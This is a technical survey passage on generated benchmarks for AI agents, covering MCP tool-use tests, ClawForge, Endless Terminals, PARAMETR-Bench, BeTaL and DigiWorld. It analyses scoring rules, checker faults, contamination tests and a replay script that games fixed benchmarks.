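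An agent that fetches only the three things listed will fail. The first agent also looked at balance sheets and income statements, which is a reasonable way to judge financial health but not the only one. Kamiński and colleagues audited 100 tasks by hand and judged 261 of the 264 required tool calls to be both supported by the record and necessary. They were auditing their own work, and another reviewer might approve fewer.

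The scoring can also be too lenient. Kamiński and colleagues say they never grade the final answer, although the last effect in the table checks it for particular words. An agent could fetch all the right data, report that Apple's earnings fell when they rose, and still pass.

The researchers tested 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 servers, counting a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. Qwen3.7-max had the highest score, 51.2%, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. Average success fell from 39% on tasks with one or two linked tool calls to 13% on those with five or more. GLM-5.1 came second with 50.3%, but it solved 71.9% of the tasks that models from its own family had helped create and 46.4% of the rest. GLM-5.1 drops to third when each model is scored without the tasks its own family helped create.

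Some of the unsolved tasks were faulty. For 104 of the 750 tasks, even the original recorded run didn't produce all the required effects, because the system had created those tasks before it enforced the fourth stage. Excluding them raised every model's score by about six points and didn't change the models' ranking.

### What people thought of the scores

Kamiński and colleagues had people review all 750 results of one model, Qwen3.6-35B. Some results had more than one reviewer, which produced 975 verdicts.

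| | People passed it | People failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passed it | 488 | 26 |
| Scorer failed it | 230 | 231 |

People agreed with the scorer on 95% of the runs it passed but only half of the runs it failed. They passed 74% of the runs overall, while the scorer passed 53%, so the benchmark seems to underrate this model by about 20 points.

In the paper's table, the chance-corrected agreement between the reviewers and the scorer is only about 0.51. The paper's summary cites 0.76 on the same measure as evidence that the scoring is reliable, but that figure is how well the reviewers agreed with each other about whether the scorer was right.

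One likely reason is that the replay can answer only calls that closely resemble recorded ones. An agent that takes a new route gets an error message, even if the route would work on the live server. The lists of required effects are also narrow. Only 15.5% of the required tool calls can be made with more than one tool, and the researchers didn't measure how many suitable tools the lists leave out. They describe the scores as lower bounds on what agents can do, and acknowledge that a study of one model can't show whether the scorer is equally strict with the other models.

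### When the answer changes during a test

A live checker can be right about the present and still fail a response that was right a few minutes earlier. If changes happen at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one change between the agent's query and the checker's is:

```
1 − e^(−gap / average time between changes)
```

Suppose the number of open bugs in a project changes every two hours on average. If the checker runs six minutes after the assistant looks up the number, the chance that it has changed is about 5%. After an hour, the chance is 39%. The risk also grows with the number of facts in the answer. In one MCP-Universe task, the assistant must report the number of open bugs in every Google project with "generative-ai" in its name. If there were ten such projects, and each count changed every two hours on average, there would be a 39% chance that at least one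 had changed after six minutes.

Another task, in which the agent must copy whichever of two projects has fewer open issues, is much safer. A single new issue won't change the answer unless the counts are nearly equal. Designers can often use comparisons like this instead of exact counts.

When a task needs an exact value, a checker could fetch it just before the agent starts and again just after it finishes. If the two values match, the agent probably saw the same one. If they differ, the system can repeat the test. For a value that only rises, such as a video's view count, it can instead accept any answer between the two.

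Running a reference agent at the same time as the tested agent shortens the gap but doesn't remove it. Yin and colleagues allow the tested agent up to 30 rounds of tool calls, so it may search for the videos several minutes after the reference agent does.

Changes over longer periods make it harder to compare models. If one team tests a model in August and another tests a rival in November, the models face different flights, weather and issues. Kamiński and colleagues measured this kind of change by repeating 246 recorded runs on the live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned exactly the same result. Results from developer tools matched 90% of the time, compared with 19% for science and health sources. Many of the differences may have been trivial, such as reordered search results, so probably fewer than 67% of answers went out of date.

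Replay avoids both problems by showing every model the same recorded data. But the recorded data go out of date, and the agent no longer has to deal with a service that is changing or down.

### When the source fails or is wrong

In the same experiment, another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. That is about a quarter of the calls that either completed or failed this way. Large services such as GitHub are probably more reliable, but a checker that depends on any live source needs a way to handle errors.

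If the server returns an error when MCP-Universe's checker requests a list of GitHub branches (parallel versions of a project's files), the checker treats the branches as missing and fails the agent. If just 2% of a checker's queries failed independently and a task needed five of them, almost 10% of correct runs would fail. A checker should retry after an error and, if it still can't get the data, report that it couldn't score the run.

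A source can also return wrong data without an error. The map and branch checkers query the same MCP servers that the agent uses. If Google Maps still lists a restaurant that closed last month, the agent can suggest it as a stop and the checker will mark it correct. The score then measures how well the agent reports Google Maps data, which may differ from what a traveler would find.

A shared fault can also penalize the better agent. Suppose a server returns only the first 30 of a project's 45 open bugs unless the caller asks for a second page. A checker that reads only one page will treat 30 as the correct answer. It will then fail an agent that reads both pages and answers 45, while passing one that stops at the first page. Comparing a sample of answers with a second source, such as the project's web page, could reveal such errors.

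### What a new server requires

| | MCP-Universe | LiveMCP-101 | DynamicMCPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | People write them | A model drafts them and people revise them | Models generate them |
| Ground truth | People write checkers | A model drafts plans and people correct them | A model extracts required effects from recorded runs |
| Upkeep | Update checkers when a service changes | Update plans when a tool changes | Record new runs when the old ones become outdated |

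For all three, someone has to set up the server and obtain any accounts or access keys it needs. The MCP-Universe documentation shows how to define a task in a short file containing the request, the servers, the response format and the checks. Its sample task asks for the current weather in San Francisco, but the only check is that the response names San Francisco, so an agent could invent the weather and pass. Checking the weather would require a custom function that queries a weather service. The documentation also strongly recommends a separate GitHub account for testing, since agents make real changes and could damage the user's projects.

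Each new LiveMCP-101 task needs a plan but no new checking program, because the judge can compare any two written results. At 71 minutes per plan, writing plans for 50 new tasks would take about 60 hours of expert time, not counting work on the requests.

DynamicMCPBench requires the least work per task. In its largest generation run, 980 goals led to 710 tasks that passed an automatic quality check. Any server that can change data must run in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm. For a company's internal systems, building the sandbox may be most of the work. It must also contain the files and database tables that the tasks refer to, because some of the generated tasks failed when these no longer existed at test time. Given how often reviewers disagreed with the scorer, a company using the system on its own servers should have people read a sample of the failed runs before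 choosing a model.

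## ClawForge and Endless Terminals: generating a task together with its setup and checker

DynamicMCPBench works out what to check from a run that an agent has already completed. Two other generators from 2026 produce the request, the initial state and the checker together, before any agent has tried the task. In *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026), people design the scenarios and a program fills them in. In *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes nearly everything, including the tests. This makes new kinds of tasks much easier to create, but the model may build the same mistake into a task and its checker.

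### A stale task in Seattle

ClawForge's agents type commands to use a simulated task board, calendar, email account and other office tools. Many tasks begin with half-finished or mistaken work already in place. From a scenario template and details such as a city, time zone and due date, the generator produces five parts:

| Part | In one Seattle task |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Check whether the next step for a software release is stale, replace it if so, and leave the next step and the sync (a meeting) correctly set |
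| Initial state | A stale, low-priority task called "Existing Seattle release follow-up", with no replacement and no sync |
| Reference commands | Six commands that complete the task |
| Checks | The old task is retired, and the new task and sync exist |
| Metadata | The scenario, the ability it tests and the style of wording |

In shortened form, the reference commands are:

```
tasks list
calendar list
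calendar today
tasks complete   Existing Seattle release follow-up
tasks add        Seattle release replacement next step
calendar add     Seattle replacement release sync
```

The generator runs these commands on the initial state, which shows that the task is solvable, much as running the repairs does in τ²-bench. An agent can use different commands, as in AndroidWorld.

The instruction leaves some requirements unclear. Asking the agent to leave the sync correctly set could suggest that a sync already exists, but the agent has to create one. The published checks for a similar task about Paris require the agent to mark at least one task as complete. An agent would apparently fail if it deleted the stale task or edited it into the right one, although many users would prefer either of these to marking a task complete when nobody had done the work.

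### Strict scoring and partial credit

Suppose an agent adds the new task and the sync but leaves the old task on the board. Anyone who looks at the board will see two next steps, one of them wrong. Under strict scoring, the agent fails, because a task counts only if it passes every required check. ClawForge also reports partial credit, a weighted average of the checks:

```
partial credit = sum of (weight × check score) / sum of weights
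```

The table applies both rules to the Seattle task, using the requirements published for the Paris task and assuming four checks with equal weights.

| What the agent does | Old task retired | New task added | Sync added | Last command worked | Partial credit | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | pass |
| Adds the new items, leaves the old task | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | fail |
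| Retires the old task, adds nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | fail |
| Lists the tasks and stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | fail |

A score of 0.75 seems too high when someone could still follow the wrong next step. Tripling the weight of the first check would lower it to 0.50. The agent that only listed the tasks gets 0.25 because it changed nothing.

Some benchmarks set a pass mark between these two rules. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of tasks on which a model scores above 60 out of 100. With that pass mark, the agent that left the stale task in place would pass.

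### Why the two scores rank models differently

ClawForge's benchmark has 362 tasks from 17 scenarios. Lai and colleagues ran seven models on it, with a limit of 25 commands per task. The table shows each model's score, in percent, on all tasks and on the 92 tasks about repairing or replacing something stale.

| Model | All tasks: strict | All tasks: partial | Repair tasks: strict | Repair tasks: partial |
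|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 78.7 | 29.3 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3 | 74.7 | 17.4 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9 | 80.8 | 12.0 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6 | 82.4 | 13.0 | 67.6 |
| o3 | 39.5 | 80.7 | 33.7 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7 | 78.8 | 26.1 | 58.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.9 | 74.0 | 18.5 | 43.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest strict score, but GPT-5.3-Codex has the most partial credit. Lai and colleagues explain that some models get most of a task right but miss a final step, while others finish more tasks but do worse on the tasks they don't finish.

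The reversal between these two models comes entirely from the repair tasks. Opus passed 27 of them and Codex passed 12. Assuming every passed task earned full credit, Opus averaged about 0.29 on the repair tasks it failed, while Codex averaged about 0.63. On the other 270 tasks, Opus was slightly ahead on both measures.

The repair tasks come from two scenarios, and the published percentages imply that each has 46 tasks. Opus passed only one task in the scenario that includes the Seattle example, but 26 in the other. Codex passed eight and four, respectively. Yet the scenarios look almost the same. A Boston task from the second one also requires the agent to retire a stale task, replace it and add a missing sync, plus update a file. The different results suggest that a detail of the wording or the checks matters a great deal. Such a detail could affect all 46 tasks in a scenario, which make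 up an eighth of the benchmark.

Small differences in the overall scores mean little. Each model attempted each task once, and even if all 362 tasks were independent, a score of 45% would have a standard error of 2.6 points. The models differed much more in some scenarios. When the agent had to finish someone's interrupted work without redoing any of it, scores ranged from 17% for Kimi-K2.5 to 90% for Opus. Agents that didn't look at the existing work first tended to create duplicates and fail.

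### A language model writes the whole task

Endless Terminals makes tasks for agents that work in a computer's command line, such as analyzing a log or reorganizing files. Gandhi and colleagues built it mainly to train models. It works in four steps:

1. A language model receives a randomly chosen category, level of complexity and scenario. It writes a request, along with hidden facts such as file contents and the expected result.
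2. The model writes the setup for a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and tests of the initial state. If the container or the tests fail, the model sees the error and tries again, for up to three rounds.
3. The model uses the hidden facts to write tests of the end state. As in τ²-bench, the task must not be solved at the start, so these tests must fail on the initial state.
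4. OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times. The task stays in the collection if at least one attempt passes.

The last step discarded about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks.

The container can be harder to write than the request. In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the method and got usable tasks from only 21 of 120 attempts. Another 86 attempts failed while the program was building the container or validating the tests. In their own generator, every task uses the same working container, and the model writes only two short scripts, one to hide a piece of text and one to find it. That produced usable scripts in 87.5% of attempts, though for a much narrower kind of task.

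### What sixteen attempts can filter out

If o3 solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the task survives the filter with probability:

```
1 − (1 − p)^16
```

A task that o3 solves 10% of the time has an 81% chance of surviving. At 1%, the chance is only 15%, even if the task is sound.

The filter is good at removing tasks that nobody could solve, for example because a file is missing. It is less reliable when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose the task is to count the failed logins in a log, which has 12 lines that each report one, followed by "last message repeated 3 times". The correct answer is 15. If the model that wrote the task stored 51 by mistake, no attempt would match and the filter would remove the task. But if it counted only the lines and stored 12, and o3 made the same mistake in two of its 16 attempts, the task would survive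 and every agent that answered 15 would fail.

| Candidate task | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A necessary file is missing | removed |
| The reference answer is wrong, and o3 never gives it | removed |
| The reference answer is wrong, and o3 sometimes gives it | kept |
| The tests accept wrong results | kept |
| The task is sound but too hard for o3 | removed |

People should read the tasks that o3 solved only once or twice, as with GSM-Symbolic's rarely solved questions. This would still miss tests that accept almost anything, since o3 would pass those every time.

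Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter creates a "capability ceiling", because it removes any task beyond o3's ability. o3 solved about half of the remaining tasks on all 16 attempts, so the collection would be poor at distinguishing between models much stronger than o3. It also seems fairly easy for other models. *Terminal-World* (2026), which presents a rival generator, reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 58.1% of Endless Terminals tasks but 38.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark written by people.

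ToolQA's math problems had the opposite bias, because its designers chose ones that ChatGPT had failed. In both cases, the selection distorts the score of the model used for filtering, so that score isn't directly comparable with other models' scores. Filtering by success is still in use. Beam's developers discarded tasks that a strong model couldn't solve within a fixed number of attempts, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

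### Keeping the hard tasks

A reference solution can show that a task is solvable even if no other model can solve it. In *Meta-Task*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) have one agent write the request, the container, a reference solution and the tests, and run them until they agree. When the same underlying model later attempted the finished tasks without the solutions, only 35.6% of its 14,040 attempts passed. They used only successful attempts for training, but a benchmark could also keep the unsolved tasks.

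However, whoever writes the solution also knows the hidden facts. If the tests require a file called `summary_final.csv` and the request never mentions that name, the reference solution will still pass. An attempt by an outside model would probably expose the omission, so reference solutions and outside attempts catch different faults. *T1* (2026), which describes another collection of tasks, required every reference solution to pass the hidden tests and then had a language model audit 15,000 tasks. In its first full review, the model accepted 5,902, rejected 5,847 and called the rest borderline. The reasons for rejection included hidden requirements and weak tests.

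### A separate validator

STAGE-Claw gives the job of finding faults to a second agent. One agent turns a short hint from a person into a task that involves real applications such as email, calendars and notes. A validation agent then checks four things:

- All the parts are present, including the setup guide, the reference answer and the checking program.
- Building the environment twice gives the same initial state.
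- A program can score the result objectively.
- The task contains real difficulties, such as conflicting sources.

The validation agent scores each task out of 100, and tasks below 80 go back for repair. Tasks needed an average of 2.67 rounds. People then reviewed the 46 tasks that had passed and rejected six (13%). The validation agent doesn't attempt the tasks itself, so it could easily miss a plausible but incorrect reference answer.

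### Building the checkers first

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with the checkers instead. For each of 33 desktop applications, an agent writes programs that read the application's data and tests them on the running software. A language model then proposes realistic tasks without seeing what the programs can check, so that it doesn't favor tasks that are easy to verify. If the existing programs can't check a proposed task, the system tries to add a new check.

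This process produced 1,000 tasks. Wei and colleagues left out another 17 because no program could fully check them. For example, a program may not be able to determine whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well assistants do work that depends on layout or appearance.

The researchers also tested the checkers on 450 easy tasks that an agent had attempted. A language model judged each result separately, and its verdict differed from the checker's on 159 tasks. The checker was at fault in 76 of these cases, and the system repaired 68 of them. On a separate set of 120 runs, the checkers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The language model agreed with people on only 79% of those runs, so it was a worse judge than the checkers, but it still helped find their faults. The method examines only disagreements,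 so it can't find mistakes that the checker and the language model share.

An independent check can reveal some of those. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tested generated websites with a second program, written separately from the first, and with human review. By both checks, 12.4% of tasks were impossible even though the first program had marked them as feasible. After the researchers' system repaired the websites, the figure was 2.3%.

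### When the task and checker share a mistake

A model that misunderstands a task can write a checker with the same misunderstanding, then test it only on solutions that share the misunderstanding. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers that 19 models wrote for 222 existing tasks, using 4,993 hidden solutions, some valid and some not. The checkers rejected 79 to 96% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21 to 70% of the valid ones.

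In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless one for looking up a customer's past disputes. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tried to test the checker, but its sample solution didn't use the missing tool, and the test never finished. In other cases, the tests passed because every sample solution followed the checker's unnecessary restriction.

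In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. Endless Terminals' filter would remove a task with such a checker, because none of o3's attempts could pass. It would keep a task whose checker accepted one approach and rejected other valid ones. The models in Yin and colleagues' study had to infer the requirements from the instruction, while Endless Terminals' test writer knows the hidden facts, so the test writer's error rate could be quite different.

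Checkers written by people also have serious faults. SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, uses tests from the original projects. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Of the 500 tasks chosen after that review, 26 turned out to have tests that accepted wrong solutions.

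### What a new domain costs

Adding a scenario to ClawForge requires a person to design the template, its starting data and its checks, and perhaps to program another simulated service. Endless Terminals may need only a few words in a prompt to add a category, provided the work can run in a container. It mostly requires computing instead. About half of the candidate tasks fail the filter, so each finished task takes around 32 attempts by o3, in addition to the computing used to write it.

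STAGE-Claw costs $35 to $40 and takes one to two hours per accepted task, so its 40 tasks cost roughly $1,500. TASTE's tasks cost about $2.50 each, but TASTE starts with working tools and data. OpenComputer needs new checking programs for each application, but later tasks can reuse them.

The designs also differ in how much work it takes to find mistakes. An error in a ClawForge template can affect dozens of tasks, but a person could read all 17 templates in a day or two. Reading all 3,255 Endless Terminals tasks would take weeks. Those tasks may also share flaws, because the same model wrote them. In Bradway and colleagues' reproduction, 99% of the generated tasks had at least one test that required exact text. Reading a random sample would expose a flaw that common but could miss rarer ones. If a reviewer read 60 tasks and found nothing wrong, as many as 5% of the collection could still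 be faulty.

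## PARAMETR-Bench: generated scientific data and generated grading criteria

A scientific analysis has many intermediate results, and an agent that gets some of them right deserves partial credit. Graders therefore need a list of criteria, but criteria written for one dataset are wrong for the next. *PARAMETR-Bench*, a 2026 project by one particle physicist, fills in the criteria with the same program that creates the data. The developer presents it as a proof of concept, and it is too small to rank models. It also includes a long-running test for contamination, which has no results yet.

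### Four analyses with hidden answers

| Task | What the agent has to find |
|---|---|
| Cepheid calibration | How the brightness of Cepheids, a type of pulsating star, depends on the length of their cycle |
| Hubble constant | How fast the universe is expanding, from invented galaxies |
| Invariant mass | The mass and decay width of an unknown particle, from simulated detector readings |
| Lissajous figures | The frequency of a power supply, from the looping curves that two electrical signals trace |

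The agent receives images, tables and text files in a container, where it can run Python and view the images. It has ten turns to finish. The generator draws new hidden values for each seed. In the Hubble task, it draws the expansion rate from a distribution centered away from the real measurements, so the agent can't rely on the textbook value.

### One galaxy from template to criterion

The generator's outputs feed both the agent's files and the grading:

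```
seed, difficulty                 →  data files, true values
true values, criterion templates →  finished criteria
response, finished criteria      →  pass or fail on each criterion
```

One criterion concerns a galaxy's redshift, the fraction by which its light has stretched on the way to Earth. The template, which the developer calls a *metarubric*, reads roughly like this:

```
Did the model find that galaxy {id} has redshift {z},
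or a value between {z_min} and {z_max}?        weight: 5
```

The generator keeps a table of the true values, and the framework makes one criterion from each row. A published example has three galaxies:

| Galaxy | True redshift | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| GID075008 | 0.02978 | 0.02928 to 0.03028 |
| GID104365 | 0.01951 | 0.01901 to 0.02001 |
| GID173179 | 0.01831 | 0.01781 to 0.01881 |

Hydrogen gives off light at a wavelength of 656.3 nanometers, which would appear at about 675.8 nanometers in the first galaxy's spectrum. An agent that read the wavelength as 675.9 would calculate a redshift of 0.0299 and pass, while one that read it as 676.3 would calculate 0.0305 and fail.

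The tolerance has to allow for noise in the data as well as for rounding. The criteria compare answers with the true value, but even a correct analysis of noisy data gives only an estimate. If a sound method's estimates of the expansion rate have a standard deviation of 1.5 units, and the criterion accepts answers within 2 units of the truth, it would fail about 18% of correct analyses. A designer can find a fair tolerance by running a reference analysis on many seeds, using only the files that the agent sees. This would also reveal bugs in the generator, such as storing one redshift but drawing the spectrum for another.

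### What the judge decides

An LLM judge reads the agent's response and passes or fails each criterion. For the redshifts, it only has to find the relevant number and check whether it is in the range. A program could do this more reliably if the agent had to report its results in a fixed format. Criteria without blanks, such as whether the agent performed a linear regression, need more interpretation. The developer prefers numerical criteria where possible, partly because the published templates alone don't reveal the answers.

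Criteria based on results also let the agent choose its method. In one particle task, the agent was supposed to read the detector's layout from an image, but Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out the layout from the data without opening the image. The developer hadn't thought of this approach but considered it valid under the task's simplified physics.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the main judge in the May 2026 tests. To check whether it favored another Claude model, the developer had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite grade all the responses again. The scores changed only slightly, with no sign of favoritism. But two judges can produce similar averages while disagreeing on individual criteria, and both could make the same mistakes. Checking a sample of the numerical verdicts with a program would be a stronger test.

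Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly tied for the highest score, ahead of GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In an earlier trial with a single seed, Gemini had scored 74% and Claude 42%, so results from one seed can be very misleading.

### The public and private seeds

The contamination test compares a model's scores on two sets of instances from the same generator. Each set has four seeds for each of the four tasks, all at the hard setting. *PARAMETR-Bench* publishes the public set (seeds 10 to 13) in full, including the data, the prompts and the finished criteria with the correct answers, but keeps the private seeds unpublished. The developer wants the public files to end up in training data, and web crawlers are much more likely to copy files than to run a generator. If a future model does significantly better on the public set than on the private one, it has probably seen the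 files.

The developer planned to return to the experiment after about a year, because new models first have to train on the published files. No follow-up results have appeared.

The original four models were tested on both sets to provide a baseline, because with only four seeds per task, one set could easily be harder by chance. If those models scored 8 points higher on the public set and a later model scored 12 points higher, only the extra 4 points could be a sign of contamination.

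The private set could leak in two ways. The generator is public, as with PhantomWiki, so anyone who guessed the private seeds could recreate the tasks. The seeds should therefore be large random numbers. The developer also sent the private tasks to the companies whose models took the test, and the answers to the companies whose models graded it. If any of these companies trained on that material, the private set would be contaminated.

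A single published copy may also have little effect on scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models. At about 100 copies, they jumped to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers changed the numbers in the problems. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest in the study had only 344 million parameters, so current models may need far fewer copies. Still, equal scores on the two seed sets could mean that a model saw the public files once and retained nothing useful.

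### How large a gap would stand out

Each set has only 16 instances. Assume that they are independent and that a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 25 points:

```
standard error of the gap = 25 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 8.8 points
smallest significant gap  = 1.96 × 8.8          ≈ 17 points
```

The true effect would have to be about 25 points to give an 80% chance of a significant result. A model that had memorized every answer might gain that much, since the best models in May scored only roughly 50 to 70%, but partial memorization would probably go undetected. A much stronger model could also score close to 100% on both sets, which would leave no room for a gap.

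The number of criteria makes the experiment look more precise than it is. Each model was graded on about 1,900 criteria per set, and if they were all independent, a gap of about three points would be significant. But each instance has nearly 120 criteria, and an agent that misreads an image early on may fail dozens of them. (The section on DigiWorld explains how to calculate confidence intervals for nested data like these.) Adding seeds would help much more than adding criteria. For an observed gap of five points to be significant, each set would need about 192 instances, or 48 seeds per task.

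### Why equal scores don't rule out familiarity

Even a very large experiment could fail to detect that a model had trained on the generator's tasks, because training on Reasoning Gym's puzzles also raised scores on new instances. The same can happen with ordinary benchmarks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split three benchmarks in half, trained the open model Olmo 3 on one half with worked solutions, and tested it on both. The table shows its accuracy in percent after training on exact copies of the questions.

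| Benchmark | Before training | Trained half | Other half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 0.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 5.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 14.2 |

On MuSR, contamination raised the score by more than 20 points, and comparing the two halves would not have revealed this. The same comparison would have worked much better on MBPP. The ZebraLogic result is harder to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already included about half of that benchmark.

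The improvement on MuSR could reflect better reasoning in general. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues also gave the model TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, and its score stayed at about 28%. This is only weak evidence against a general improvement, because random guessing scores about 24% and the test may have been too hard for the model. The researchers recommend reporting a related control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. For *PARAMETR-Bench*, a control could be a new set of physics analyses with a different structure. If a later model improved on both seed sets but not on the control, some of its improvement would probably be due to familiarity with the four tasks.

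### Easy tasks that were harder than medium ones

*PARAMETR-Bench*'s generator has easy, medium and hard settings, which change the noise, the amount of data and the tolerance. The developer chose these settings by judging what a person would find difficult, then tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with two seeds per task. Both models scored lowest on the hard setting but did better on medium than on easy.

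The developer suggests that difficulty for people may not match difficulty for language models, or that two seeds were too few. The second explanation is plausible because each model attempted eight instances per setting. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, even a 24-point difference between two settings could be chance.

The developer also cites the scoring. A template's weight stays the same however many criteria it produces, so an agent loses a third of the template's credit for getting one galaxy out of three wrong, but only a thirtieth for one out of 30. This makes scores on small datasets more erratic but doesn't lower them on average, because an agent that misreads 10% of galaxies loses an average of 10% of the credit with either number of galaxies. A more direct reason may be that extra data can make an analysis easier. A line fitted through 30 galaxies is less sensitive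 to one bad measurement than a line fitted through three.

### BeTaL: adjusting the settings by measurement

A designer can avoid this problem by measuring difficulty and changing the settings until it is right. Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, give this job to a language model. Their method, BeTaL (Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop), starts with a generator, a list of adjustable parameters and a target accuracy, such as 50%:

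```
repeat 10 times:
    the designer model proposes parameter values
    the generator makes problems with those values
    the target model attempts the problems
    the designer model receives the accuracy as feedback
return the values that came closest to the target accuracy
```

The researchers tested the method on three generators. The first makes problems that require finding the series of arithmetic operations that turns one number into another. The second moves and rotates a board and the particles on it, and the task is to work out where the particles end up. The third makes airline tasks for τ-bench, with one to six actions, one to three passengers and up to three bags. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 were each used as the designer, and o4-mini was always the target model. The target accuracies were 25, 50, 75 and 90%.

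On the board problems, the designers usually started with high values and then lowered them. They made problems easier mostly by keeping the board still, since every particle moves with it.

The table shows the average gap between o4-mini's accuracy and the target on new problems generated with the chosen values. The random search tries ten settings and often starts from a variation of one that worked well.

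| Method | Arithmetic | Board | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random setting | 21.2 | 25.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5, one try without feedback | 28.3 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Random search | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| BeTaL with GPT-5 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| BeTaL with Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| BeTaL with Grok 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

GPT-5's unaided guesses were worse than random settings on two of the three generators, so language models can misjudge difficulty as badly as people do. Feedback helped GPT-5 a great deal but made no difference to Claude Opus 4.1 on arithmetic, where a single try had already come within 11.7 points.

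Dsouza and colleagues report that BeTaL is two to four times as accurate as the alternatives, but their table shows an improvement of only 1.1 to 2.8 times over random search. They repeated each experiment three times, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at ±4 to 13 points for BeTaL and ±10 to 12 for random search. BeTaL is probably more accurate, since it did better in all nine comparisons, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

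Small samples also make the search less reliable. Each round of the arithmetic search used ten problems, so at a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 16 points. The closest of ten such measurements will often be close by luck. With GPT-5 as designer, the airline gap was 5.3 points during the search and 13.2 on new problems. Retesting the best few settings on new problems before choosing one would reduce this error.

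Settings tuned for one model can be useful for others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about as well as o4-mini on the airline tasks. On the other two generators, their scores were further from the targets, but problems that were harder for o4-mini were generally harder for them too. As with Endless Terminals' filter, though, the score of the model used for tuning means little. Retuning for a stronger model also creates a different test, so scores from before and after aren't comparable.

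The method works only if the parameters can produce the required difficulty. Claude Opus 4.1 designed its own list of parameters for the airline tasks, such as how cooperative the customer is. With that list, BeTaL came within two points of some medium and hard targets but missed the easier targets by up to 24 points, compared with about 16 for the list people designed.

Like LPDS's search for hard word problems, BeTaL can misclassify faulty problems as difficult, so someone still has to read a sample of the failures.

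## DigiWorld: millions of verified configurations and how to average over them

If a test always starts in the same state, an agent can pass it by repeating a recording of an earlier success. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (May 2026), D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta tested this with a script of about one megabyte that repeats the clicks and keystrokes from a frontier model's successful runs without seeing the screen. On OSWorld, a set of 369 fixed desktop tasks, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, their own benchmark, which changes the data, appearance and starting screen between runs, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. This variation makes replaying a recording much less effective, but it also creates configurations that may be broken and scores that are harder to average.

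### A script that never looks at the screen

| Benchmark | Source of the recordings | Model's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The half-point gap on OSWorld amounts to about two tasks, so the scores are effectively tied. The MobileWorld scores cover only 96 of its 201 tasks because the others couldn't run reliably.

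The script can beat the model because it copies only the model's successes. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the researchers record *k* independent attempts. The script has something to replay if at least one of them succeeded. If the task always starts in the same state and the apps always respond in the same way, that recording will work every time:

```
chance that the script solves the task = 1 − (1 − p)^k
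```

This is also the formula for pass@k, so the script's expected score over all the tasks equals the model's pass@k. Here are three invented tasks:

| Task | Model, one attempt | Script from 4 attempts | Script from 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| Hard | 10% | 34% | 88% |
| Average | 50% | 76% | 96% |

With enough attempts, the script's score approaches 100% on any fixed benchmark, as long as the model sometimes solves each task. Real benchmarks aren't perfectly repeatable, so a recording occasionally fails.

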